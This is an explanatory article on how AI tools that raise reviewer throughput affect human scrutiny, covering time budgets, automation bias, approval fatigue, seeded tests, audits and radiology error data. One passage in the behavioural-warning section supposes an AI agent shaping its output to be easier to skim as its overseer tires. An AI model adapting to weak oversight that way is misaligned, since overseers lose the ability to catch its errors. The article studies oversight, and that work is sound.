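# How throughput gains from AI decision support affect the scrutiny each decision receives

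## What per-decision scrutiny is and how volume acts on it

AI decision support is software that works on a case before a person decides it. It may score a scan, draft a report, rank a fraud alert or propose a code change. The reviewer is the person who must then accept or reject the case. Reviewers include radiologists, airport baggage screeners, patent examiners, fraud analysts, software developers and people paid to rate an AI model's answers. Throughput is the number of decisions a reviewer completes in a given time. Per-decision scrutiny is the time and effort the reviewer spends judging one case, excluding clerical work such as opening files and typing up results. The reviewer's working hours limit both throughput and scrutiny.

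### The time budget

A reviewer who works 480 minutes a day and decides 40 cases has an average of 12 minutes for each. If the same reviewer decides 400 cases, the average falls to 1.2 minutes, whatever software they use. Software can change how much of that time goes to clerical work, $c$, and how much goes to judgement, $s$.

Suppose that of the 12 minutes, 9 are clerical and 3 are judgement. A tool that removes all of the clerical work and leaves the judging alone brings a case down to 3 minutes, so the day now holds 160 cases, four times as many as before. In general, throughput can rise by a factor of at most

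$$\frac{c+s}{s}$$

before judgement time has to shrink. Real tools rarely get clerical work down to nothing, since somebody still has to open the case and record the decision. If half a minute of it remains, the ceiling drops to 12/3.5, or about 3.4-fold. Push on to a tenfold rise and the 1.2 minutes per case must cover that half minute too, which leaves 0.7 minutes (42 seconds) for a judgement that used to take three.

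The ceiling depends heavily on how the reviewer's time was divided before the tool arrived. If the numbers are swapped, so that 3 minutes are clerical and 9 are judgement, throughput can rise by only a third before it cuts into judgement time. For a reviewer with almost no paperwork, nearly any increase reduces the time spent looking at each case.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that a machine cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this rule to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert needs about 404 minutes to do a task and about 109 to review a finished output, using the benchmark's grading time as an estimate of review time. If the expert reviews every output at that pace, the work can go at most 3.7 times faster, even with a model that produces its draft instantly. OpenAI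 reported in its announcement that the models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's own time.

All of this assumes that judging a case takes as long with the tool as without it, which need not be true. A tool that points to the passage that decides a case may let a reviewer judge it equally well in less time. A tool can also add work. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions such as patent offices and courts, Naito (2026) separates judging an AI output from working out what kind of statement it contains and from acting on the verdict. Naito argues that greater accuracy doesn't reduce the work involved in the other two tasks, and that judging takes less work largely because reviewers skip some of it.

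Naito also states the budget for a whole institution. The number of cases, multiplied by the time each one needs at the proper depth, must not exceed the reviewer time available. Beyond that point, some cases go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. In the example, 400 cases at 3 minutes each require 1,200 minutes of judgement, but only 280 minutes remain in the day after clerical work. Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how fast the catch rate (the share of real errors that the reviewer detects) falls as time per case shrinks. That has to be measured, because a reviewer might lose little by going from three minutes to two and a great deal by going from two to one.

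Higher volume also increases the number of missed errors even when the scrutiny of each case stays the same. If 2% of cases contain an error and the reviewer catches 90% of those errors, a day of 40 cases lets through an average of 0.08 errors, or one every twelve or thirteen working days. A day of 400 cases lets through 0.8, or close to one a day. This is not a loss if a colleague used to review the other 360 cases equally well. If nobody used to review them, the reviewer now catches errors that previously went through.

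### Right and wrong decisions

A decision to accept or reject a case has four possible outcomes. Rejecting a faulty case catches an error, and accepting it misses one. Rejecting a sound case is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. The catch rate is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer rejects. The rejection rate is the share of all cases that the reviewer rejects, so it counts both caught errors and false alarms.

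Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) briefly introduces. In this theory, every case gives the reviewer some strength of evidence that something is wrong. The evidence is stronger on average for faulty cases than for sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any case whose evidence exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same framework for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

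A reviewer can thus start missing more errors either by getting worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones or by becoming readier to accept. An example shows how these differ. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are faulty, and the evidence follows a bell curve of equal width for faulty and sound cases. The reviewer starts with a d′ of 2 and a threshold midway between the two averages. If the reviewer becomes readier to accept, d′ stays at 2 but the threshold for rejecting rises by half a standard deviation. If the reviewer discriminates worse, d′ falls to 1 and the threshold stays midway between the averages.

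| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 143 | 23% |
| Readier to accept | 69 | 60 | 13% |
| Discriminates worse | 69 | 278 | 35% |

The catch rate falls by the same amount in both cases, but the rejection rate falls for the reviewer who has grown lenient and rises for the one who can no longer tell good cases from bad. A manager who watches only rejections would worry about the first reviewer and might congratulate the second. Instructions or incentives can move the lenient reviewer's threshold, but the other reviewer needs more time, better information or rest.

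A stricter threshold for raising the alarm and a loss of sensitivity are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that when false alarms are close to zero from the start, they can barely fall further, so the two look the same. Many review jobs have false alarm rates this low. Rare errors are a further complication because people miss a larger share of them, an effect that baggage screening shows best. Telling the two apart also requires knowing which cases were faulty, so some organisations plant known errors in the work as seeded tests.

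### How scrutiny falls, and how it can hold

Higher volume can lower scrutiny by leaving the reviewer less time, by wearing down attention, or by encouraging reliance on the AI's answer. These effects often occur together, but they are separate, and a reviewer with plenty of time can still review a decision poorly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists too little time to see the relevant cues as one obstacle to noticing a problem, and lapses of attention, motivation and training as others.

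Attention can fade through habituation. The standard definition in biology, quoted from Rankin and colleagues in the review *Habituation to pain*, is a weakening of response with repeated stimulation that is not caused by tired senses or muscles. In review work, it means that attention to a prompt or alert falls after many harmless repetitions. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed computer users for three weeks and found that they heeded security warnings substantially less over time. The decline was much slower among users whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Tiredness would not obviously explain that difference, since a warning that looks new is no less tiring to read. Higher throughput directly increases habituation because reviewers see more repetitions each day.

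Fatigue also reduces scrutiny. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own. Users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also describes a slower process, in which operators lose the skills they would need to step in as the system does more by itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

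Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* includes the classic definition from Mosier and colleagues, which says that people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias covers errors of omission, when the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation. It differs from simple leniency because a reviewer who relies on the AI also raises false alarms when it flags a sound case.

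Scrutiny depends partly on how much effort it takes to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Many review screens require only one click to accept a suggestion but a written reason to reject it, and that extra work is a greater burden for a reviewer with a long queue.

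Time pressure does not always make people defer to AI more often, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement, and the rate was about the same with and without time pressure. The estimates that resulted from these reversals seemed less accurate under time pressure. The study had too few cases for more than descriptive statistics. Experts who have already committed to an answer are also probably harder to sway than a busy reviewer who sees the AI's answer first.

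Scrutiny can also hold if reviewers shift their effort to the cases that need it. On the day with 400 cases and 280 minutes of judgement, an even split gives each case 42 seconds. If a model's score picks out the 80 most doubtful cases, the reviewer can give each of those the full three minutes and still have 40 minutes for the other 320, or seven and a half seconds each. The average is 42 seconds in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how the reviewer divided the time. The catch rate depends on how many of the errors fall among the 80. If nine in ten do, it may barely change, but if the score is no better than chance, four-fifths of the errors will get only a glance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends this kind of sorting by risk for the oversight of AI agents, together with a maximum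 load per reviewer. Mathematical models of reviewer capacity are attempts to find that limit.

### Two readings of rising acceptance

Suppose a company installs a tool, volume rises, and reviewers accept a growing share of what they see. The tool may have improved, so that more of its output deserves acceptance and lighter checking is sensible. Or reviewers may have begun to check less than the remaining errors warrant. Either explanation would lead to more acceptance and less time per case.

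Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish habituation from justified trust by studying 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on the software-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. They concede that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

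That argument is weaker than it looks, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and a reviewer who knows that errors have become rarer has good reason to spend less time looking for them. Lijo models this. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average if there is one, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. By his formulas, if the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to about 4, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from about 92% to 58%. Yet the number of errors that get through stays at about 0.85 per hundred cases, because there are fewer to catch.

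A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% checks for less than a minute and lets through about 8.5 errors per hundred cases, ten times as many. This saves about 12 minutes on each case at first, but later losses from the missed errors turn the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. These figures depend on the model's assumptions that detection follows a simple curve and that reviewers choose their effort to minimise total cost. Still, they suggest that an audit counting the errors left in accepted cases would separate the two readings. Time spent, comments written and even the catch rate can all fall while a reviewer is behaving sensibly.

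Field data seldom include such an audit. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out to double its output of code changes with AI. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is consistent with justified trust. But reversals are a coarse measure of quality, and automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of changes to about 84% over the same period, may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. Asking reviewers does not settle the question either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to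 AI agents, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Few researchers have observed a tenfold rise in one reviewer's throughput. Most of the evidence comes from much smaller changes, such as the doubling in that company, and is hard to extrapolate to a tenfold rise. For the reviewer with nine minutes of clerical work and three of judgement per decision, doubling throughput need not reduce judging time, but a tenfold rise cuts it by at least three-fifths.

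## How scrutiny is measured

An organisation that wants to know whether higher throughput has reduced scrutiny can time its reviewers, count what they reject, plant errors for them to find, have someone else re-judge a sample of their cases, or wait to see how the decisions turn out. Timing comes closest to measuring scrutiny directly. The other methods measure its results, and most are also affected by something other than the reviewer's care, such as the quality of the AI's work or the difficulty of the planted errors.

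### Active viewing time

Active viewing time is the time a reviewer spends looking at an open case. Researchers usually infer it from software logs. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* measured reading time from when a radiologist opened a chest X-ray to when the same radiologist transcribed it. Logged time can include interruptions such as phone calls, so the study dropped every reading longer than 51 seconds. This cutoff removes interrupted readings, but also any X-ray that a radiologist studied for a full minute.

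Some studies have only the times at which radiologists signed off their reports. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans of the bowel, used the gap between one sign-off and the next, so a scan signed off at 9:30 after an X-ray at 9:00 counted as 30 minutes of reading, including any breaks. To better isolate the time spent on scrutiny, it averaged only the scans in which the radiologist reported no polyp, because positive scans take longer. The same precaution makes sense wherever a rejection takes more writing than an acceptance. Otherwise, a reviewer who starts missing errors will write fewer rejections and seem to be examining cases faster. Timing a sample directly is another way to check the logs. Sexauer and Bestler (2022), in *Time Is Money*, compared 329 directly timed reports with the timestamps of 108,310 examinations.

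Turnaround time differs from viewing time because it includes any wait in the queue. *An Important and Often Ignored Turnaround Time in Radiology* defines the radiologist's turnaround as the time between the scan becoming available and the report becoming available. An overloaded reviewer can therefore have a long turnaround and a very short viewing time. In the GitHub data that Yu and colleagues analysed, the median time from the opening of a code change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the changes were mostly waiting during that time, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers became more careful.

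Even an accurate measure of viewing time does not show what reviewers achieved in that time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met legal requirements. With an AI assistant, they worked 24% to 34% faster and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. Medical research often lacks the data to compare speed with accuracy in this way. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found that few studies of AI-assisted reading reported time, and those that did defined it inconsistently. At the extremes, time fell from 170 to 66 seconds in one study and rose slightly in another.

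### Rejection rate

The rejection rate is easy to collect because the software already records every verdict. When it covers only AI recommendations, people often call it the override rate. A drop in the rate can mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have become less careful, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Suppose a reviewer decides 1,000 cases, of which 100 contain an error, and catches 80% of the errors while wrongly rejecting 2% of the sound cases. The rejection rate is 9.8%. A year later it has fallen below 4%. Here are two ways that could have happened, with the false-alarm rate unchanged:

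| | Errors present | Catch rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Rejection rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 100 | 80% | 80 | 18 | 9.8% | 20 |
| Better tool, same reviewer | 20 | 80% | 16 | 20 | 3.6% | 4 |
| Same tool, lazier reviewer | 100 | 20% | 20 | 18 | 3.8% | 80 |

The less careful reviewer lets through twenty times as many errors as the careful reviewer with the better tool, but their rejection rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000 cases, chance alone can shift a rejection rate by more than one percentage point.

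The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this comparison and holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. That claim is too strong for short records, because a careful operator may have nothing to override for weeks if the machine errs once in a thousand cases. But the comparison does limit the share of errors the reviewer can have caught. If 10% of cases are faulty and the reviewer rejects 3.8%, the reviewer has caught at most 38% of the errors, and fewer if any of those rejections were false alarms.

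A count of overrides also combines good ones with bad ones. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* switched to wrong advice 38 times, but they also made 29 switches that corrected a mistake. Doctors often dismiss automated warnings about prescriptions, so *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on both how common the dismissals were and whether they were appropriate. Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who assessed teaching videos agreed much less with planted AI errors than with correct AI output (2.73 against 3.85 on average), but they rarely revised their own ratings, so a count of revisions would have missed much of what they noticed.

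### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly, because whoever planted the errors knows where they are. Airports have long run such tests with threat image projection, which inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags.

The main difficulty is getting enough seeds. If a reviewer catches 80% of 50 seeds, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

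and the 95% margin is about 11 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving that margin takes four times as many seeds. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70%, a manager needs about 290 seeds before the change and 290 after it. If seeds make up 2% of the work, 290 of them take 14,500 cases to deliver. A reviewer who decides 400 cases a day gets through those in 36 working days, while one who decides 40 needs more than a year. High throughput at least makes a reviewer quicker to test.

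Pooling results from many people helps if the question is about the group. In a test described by the programmer Simon Willison, each of 1,053 people saw one dangerous command. That is enough to estimate the share of people who caught it to within about two percentage points, but a single command per person gives almost no information about how reliable any one of them is.

Ranking individual screeners takes more data than comparing groups. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million seeded images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. In the earlier part of the study, about 100 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that real differences between screeners accounted for 70% of the variation in their scores. That is enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues want at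 least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 seeds per screener, more than any of them had seen, because scores had risen towards the maximum and differed little between screeners.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had already encountered this ceiling. With an easy set of images for cabin bags, screeners' scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months of data. A harder set for checked baggage gave 0.70 after one month, although that system also used fixed images of whole bags, which removes another source of noise. Screeners in the cabin-bag study also varied in how often they raised the alarm when there was no seed, from 0% to 19%. A screener who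 rejected every bag would catch every seed, so a good test also needs known clean cases to reveal false alarms.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested software that checks the answers an AI model draws from databases. The software withheld 70% to 90% of the errors planted to test its AI-judge checks and all of those planted to test its simpler rule-based checks, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. Tests of human reviewers carry the same risk, because people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

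Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on seeds, which were projected images, with their results on nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images. Seed scores still predicted covert test results. A screener one standard deviation above average on seeds had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Seeds therefore seem better for ranking reviewers, or tracking them over time, than for estimating the share of real errors they catch.

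Reviewers can also learn to recognise seeds. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners judged about a third of projected images unrealistic. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, catch rates rose even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

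Finally, planting errors makes errors more common, which makes people less likely to miss them. Seeds appeared in 2.9% of bags at that airport, where real bombs are extremely rare. The extra alertness may help if it carries over to real threats, but an organisation that stopped planting seeds could not count on keeping the catch rate it measured with them. Screeners who see threats only as seeds may also assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no seed.

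### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of cases without seeing the original verdict or the AI's output. This method finds real errors and easily separates the two explanations in the table. The careful reviewer with the better tool leaves 4 errors among 964 accepted cases, and the lazier reviewer leaves 80 among 962. A random sample of 100 accepted cases would contain 0.4 errors on average for the first reviewer and about 8 for the second. The sample has to include accepted cases because missed errors end up there.

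*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) illustrates why the second reviewer should not see what the AI found. Reviewers looked for defects in AI-made video advertisements. Without the AI's findings, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague did. With the findings on screen, the same reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that others marked on the same advertisements. An auditor who had seen those findings would probably have agreed with the reviewers too, but that agreement would have meant little. The study scored the AI against labels from people who had not seen its output.

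In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, experts re-examined 300 dismissed warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, without knowing how often each doctor dismissed such warnings. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.93. This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but they could still have made the same mistakes. Because the sample included only dismissed warnings, the study could not measure how many of the warnings that doctors followed were wrong.

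The second reviewer also misses errors, and one who finds 80% of them will understate the number left in accepted cases by a fifth. The method also requires many cases when errors are rare. Lijo calculates that after $k$ audits of AI drafts that find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/k$ at 95% confidence, or 3% after 100 audits. Showing that the rate is below 0.85%, the level at which checking is no longer worthwhile in Lijo's example, takes 352 clean cases in a row.

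### Later outcomes

Some decisions eventually prove right or wrong. For example, a cleared patient turns out to have cancer, a customer reports a fraud that an analyst dismissed, or a court strikes down a patent. These outcomes matter more than any auditor's opinion, but they arrive late, when the tool and the staff may already have changed, and many errors are never discovered.

Naito expresses the selection problem in symbols. If an institution reviews $V$ cases, a share $p$ of them contain errors, and reviewers catch a share $d$ of those errors, then the institution observes $Vpd$ errors and misses $Vp(1-d)$. In the example, the manager sees 16 caught errors with the better tool and 20 with the lazier reviewer, so the lazier reviewer looks, if anything, more productive. The manager doesn't see the 4 errors missed with the better tool or the 80 missed by the lazier reviewer unless something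 later exposes them.

Outcome measures that cover only the rejected cases have the same flaw. *Computed tomographic colonography* tracked each radiologist's positive predictive value, the share of positive reports that are correct. In the table, the lazier reviewer scores 53% on this measure (20 of 38 rejections) and the careful one 45% (16 of about 36), because errors are rarer in the careful reviewer's cases. The study also tracked how often each radiologist referred patients and found polyps, but those rates depend on how many patients have polyps.

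### Warning signs in behaviour

Audits and outcomes take time, so Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring behaviour during the work. They would look for review times that drop while the approval rate stays the same, or that fail to rise as an AI agent's work becomes more complex. Other signs are disagreement that declines over time and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They would also plant known errors, and missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Finally, they suggest checking whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, in case the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

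Declining disagreement amounts to a falling rejection rate, which a better tool also produces. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of the signs based on time and on asking questions against known errors. In the study, 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not expose. Participants fixed 28 of these defects.

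Time on the task was the clearest sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of that gap is probably because participants who caught the defect then had to repair it and test the repair. Eye movements, heart rate, breathing and confidence were not reliable signs. In 34 of 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

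Counting requests for evidence would have badly misled a manager. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have found the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Participants obtained evidence that could expose the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. Between the first and second halves of the experiment, the share of tasks with extra checks stayed at about 91%, while the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51% as the checks became better aimed. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing than unsuccessful ones did (62% against 43%), so measuring engagement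 by logged activity could underrate people who stop to think.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, found a weaker link between viewing time and catching errors. They gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested single lines of code and occasionally inserted a wrong one on purpose. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer of the wrong lines, but the correlation was only −0.26, about what chance could produce in a group that size. The share of all suggestions that a student accepted with one keystroke had a correlation of 0.73 with accepting wrong lines. This is partly automatic, because a student who accepts nearly every suggestion will also accept the wrong ones.

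One of the two studies timed a whole task and the other timed a single line, which may explain part of their disagreement. People also differ in their normal pace. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-rated thoroughness was informative mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating. A reviewer's own past viewing times may likewise be a fairer baseline than one threshold for the whole staff.

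Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. Reviewers who know their employer tracks viewing time can leave a case open while they do something else. Reviewers who must show that they seek evidence can ask the agent to check its own work, as some participants in the programming experiment did. Seeds are harder to game because reviewers do not know which cases are tests, but some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on seeds, which gives screeners a reason to learn what a seed looks like.

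## Less time per case: reading speed and missed findings in radiology

Radiologists were under pressure to read faster long before they began using AI. Their hospitals often record how many scans they read and which findings they were later found to have missed. Those records, along with a few experiments, show how spending less time per case affects the share of findings radiologists catch without AI.

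### The speed–accuracy trade-off

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with a model of evidence accumulation. In its simplest version, a person choosing between two answers, such as normal and abnormal, takes in noisy evidence piece by piece. Each piece moves a running total towards one answer or the other, and the person decides once the total reaches a threshold on either side. Someone in a hurry lowers the thresholds, so the total reaches one sooner, but a short run of misleading evidence is more likely to push it to the wrong one.

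If $v$ is the average strength of the evidence per unit of time, $\sigma$ the amount of noise and $a$ the height of each threshold, the probability of a correct answer, $P$, and the average time to reach it, $T$, are

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/\sigma^2}}, \qquad T=\frac{a}{v}\,(2P-1)$$

Suppose a reader gets 99% of decisions right at a normal pace and then lowers the thresholds to save time:

| Time per decision | Correct | Errors per 100 |
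|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 1 |
| Three-quarters | 97% | 3 |
| Half | 93% | 7 |
| A quarter | 84% | 16 |
| A tenth | 73% | 27 |

Guessing would be right half the time. Reading for the full normal time adds 49 percentage points to that, and a reader who takes only a quarter of the time gains 34 of them. The last quarter of the time adds less than two. Accuracy therefore falls only slightly with a moderate speed-up but sharply with a large one. But even the moderate speed-up nearly triples the number of errors, which matters if each one is a missed cancer.

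A person reading a scan also has to decide when to stop searching it. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) use a model with one threshold for calling a spot suspicious and another for ending the search. A reader who stops early misses any abnormalities in the areas they haven't examined.

How much accuracy a reader loses by spending less time depends on how visible the abnormality is. If one abnormality takes a minute to find on average and another takes ten, and the chance of finding each stays constant from second to second, a reader who looks for ten minutes will almost always find the first and will find the second 63% of the time. In five minutes, the reader will find the first 99% of the time and the second 39% of the time. Laboratory experiments with chest X-rays show a similar pattern. Radiologists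 spotted obvious cancers in a quarter of a second but sometimes missed subtle ones even with unlimited time. Overall, they did about as well in four seconds as with no limit.

### Reading at twice the speed

*The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes the most direct test, an experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues. Five experienced radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, which averaged 10 minutes and 9 seconds per scan. They read another 12 of similar difficulty in half their normal time. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 readings (10%) to 16 in 60 (27%), and four of the five radiologists did worse.

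The difference of 17 percentage points has a 95% margin of about 14 points either way, and even that margin treats the 60 readings as independent, though they came from only five people. The experiment is good evidence that halving the time does harm, but it doesn't reliably show how much. The accumulation model predicts that an error rate of 10% at normal speed would rise to about 19% at half the time, an increase that is within the margin.

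The results may be worse than the model predicts, because the radiologists also had to dictate their reports in the time allowed and may not have been able to talk twice as fast. If dictation took three minutes at either speed, the time left for looking at the images fell from about seven minutes to about two.

Five of the 16 fast misses were on the simplest scans, which involved no contrast dye, no earlier scan for comparison and no complex findings. Sokolovskaya and colleagues conclude that haste makes radiologists miss obvious abnormalities too, but a small abnormality can be hard to see even on a simple scan. The experiment also prevented radiologists from putting a complicated case aside until they were fresher, as they can when hurried in ordinary practice.

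### Busy shifts and busy days

Hospital records contain far more errors than any experiment, but the causes are harder to identify. Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, analysed 2.9 million examinations from the 2015 quality records of a teleradiology practice, which reads scans remotely. Checks by other radiologists and the practice's quality process found 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15%. Shifts averaged 68 examinations overall, but those with a major discrepancy averaged 119.

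That looks like strong evidence against high volume, but the gap would appear even if every examination carried the same risk. A shift of 200 examinations offers ten times as many chances of an error as a shift of 20, so shifts with errors are bound to be busier. If errors fall at random, the average size of a shift containing one is roughly the mean plus the variance divided by the mean:

$$67.6+\frac{60.24^2}{67.6}\approx 121$$

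The observed 119 is almost exactly what equal risk would produce. Hanna and colleagues' finding that errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift is more informative. It suggests fatigue, provided that the radiologists weren't reading more in those hours.

A smaller Dutch study by Kasalak and colleagues compared each radiologist's workload with their own norm, which removes differences between fast and slow readers. Allegretto, in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*, reports that radiologists' workloads averaged 121% of their daily norm on the days they made 49 errors in CT scans. Fifteen of the errors happened on days that were quieter than usual. Errors did not become more common towards the end of the day, but the study covered office hours, which end well before errors peaked in Hanna and colleagues' study.

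By the same arithmetic, a figure of 121% would arise even with equal risk per scan if a radiologist's daily workload had a standard deviation of about 46% of its average. The sample also included only errors that somebody noticed. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Workload and Radiology Diagnostic Errors* (2023), the researchers found them through addenda, the notes that radiologists attach to a report when they correct it. Errors are often noticed because the patient comes back for another scan, so if busy days bring more very ill patients, who return sooner, errors made on those days are more likely to be noticed.

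Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided the problem of counting shifts by calculating errors per scan. They studied 643 errors that specialists in brain and spine imaging made at one American hospital between 2014 and 2020. They grouped shifts by the number of scans read, then divided the errors in each group by the scans in that group. The times in the table assume a nine-hour shift with no breaks, since the hospital's shifts varied in length.

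| Scans in the shift | Minutes available per scan | Known errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 24 | 22 or more | 1.59 |
| 25 to 66 | 8 to 22 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 6 to 8 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | under 6 | 2.07 |

Ivanovic and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to the small number of such shifts. The rate was 1.34 on shifts of 19 scans or fewer and 2.26 times as high on shifts of 67 to 90. That is an increase of 126%, which they report as "226% higher". If volume were the whole cause, limiting every shift to 19 scans would cut the overall rate of 2.36 by 43%, though they report 57%.

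This is better evidence that the risk per scan rises with volume, but it has limitations. The researchers chose the boundaries between groups to make the differences as statistically significant as possible, which exaggerates them. They also knew of only a fraction of the errors. By published estimates, 2% to 6% of radiology examinations contain major errors, roughly ten to twenty-five times the rate in this database. Finally, they did not adjust for how difficult the scans were. The true effect of volume is larger than it looks if busy shifts include many quick, normal head scans, and smaller if they bring harder emergencies.

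### Difficult cases take longer

The difficulty of a scan can even reverse the apparent effect of reading speed. In an earlier study of the same department, Ivanovic and colleagues matched scans containing errors with error-free scans of the same type by the same radiologist. Patient Safety Solutions notes that errors were associated with higher shift volume but also with longer reading times, which averaged 16.3 minutes for scans with errors and 14.8 for those without. This is probably because difficult scans take longer to read and still lead to more errors, since the extra time itself is unlikely to cause mistakes.

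AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which reading times were almost the same, at 25.8 minutes for 27 CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes for controls. The times varied so much that a sample of this size could easily miss a real difference of several minutes. Such observational studies reveal little about the effect of haste unless they compare equally difficult cases. Patent offices come closer to a proper test because they set the hours an examiner gets per application.

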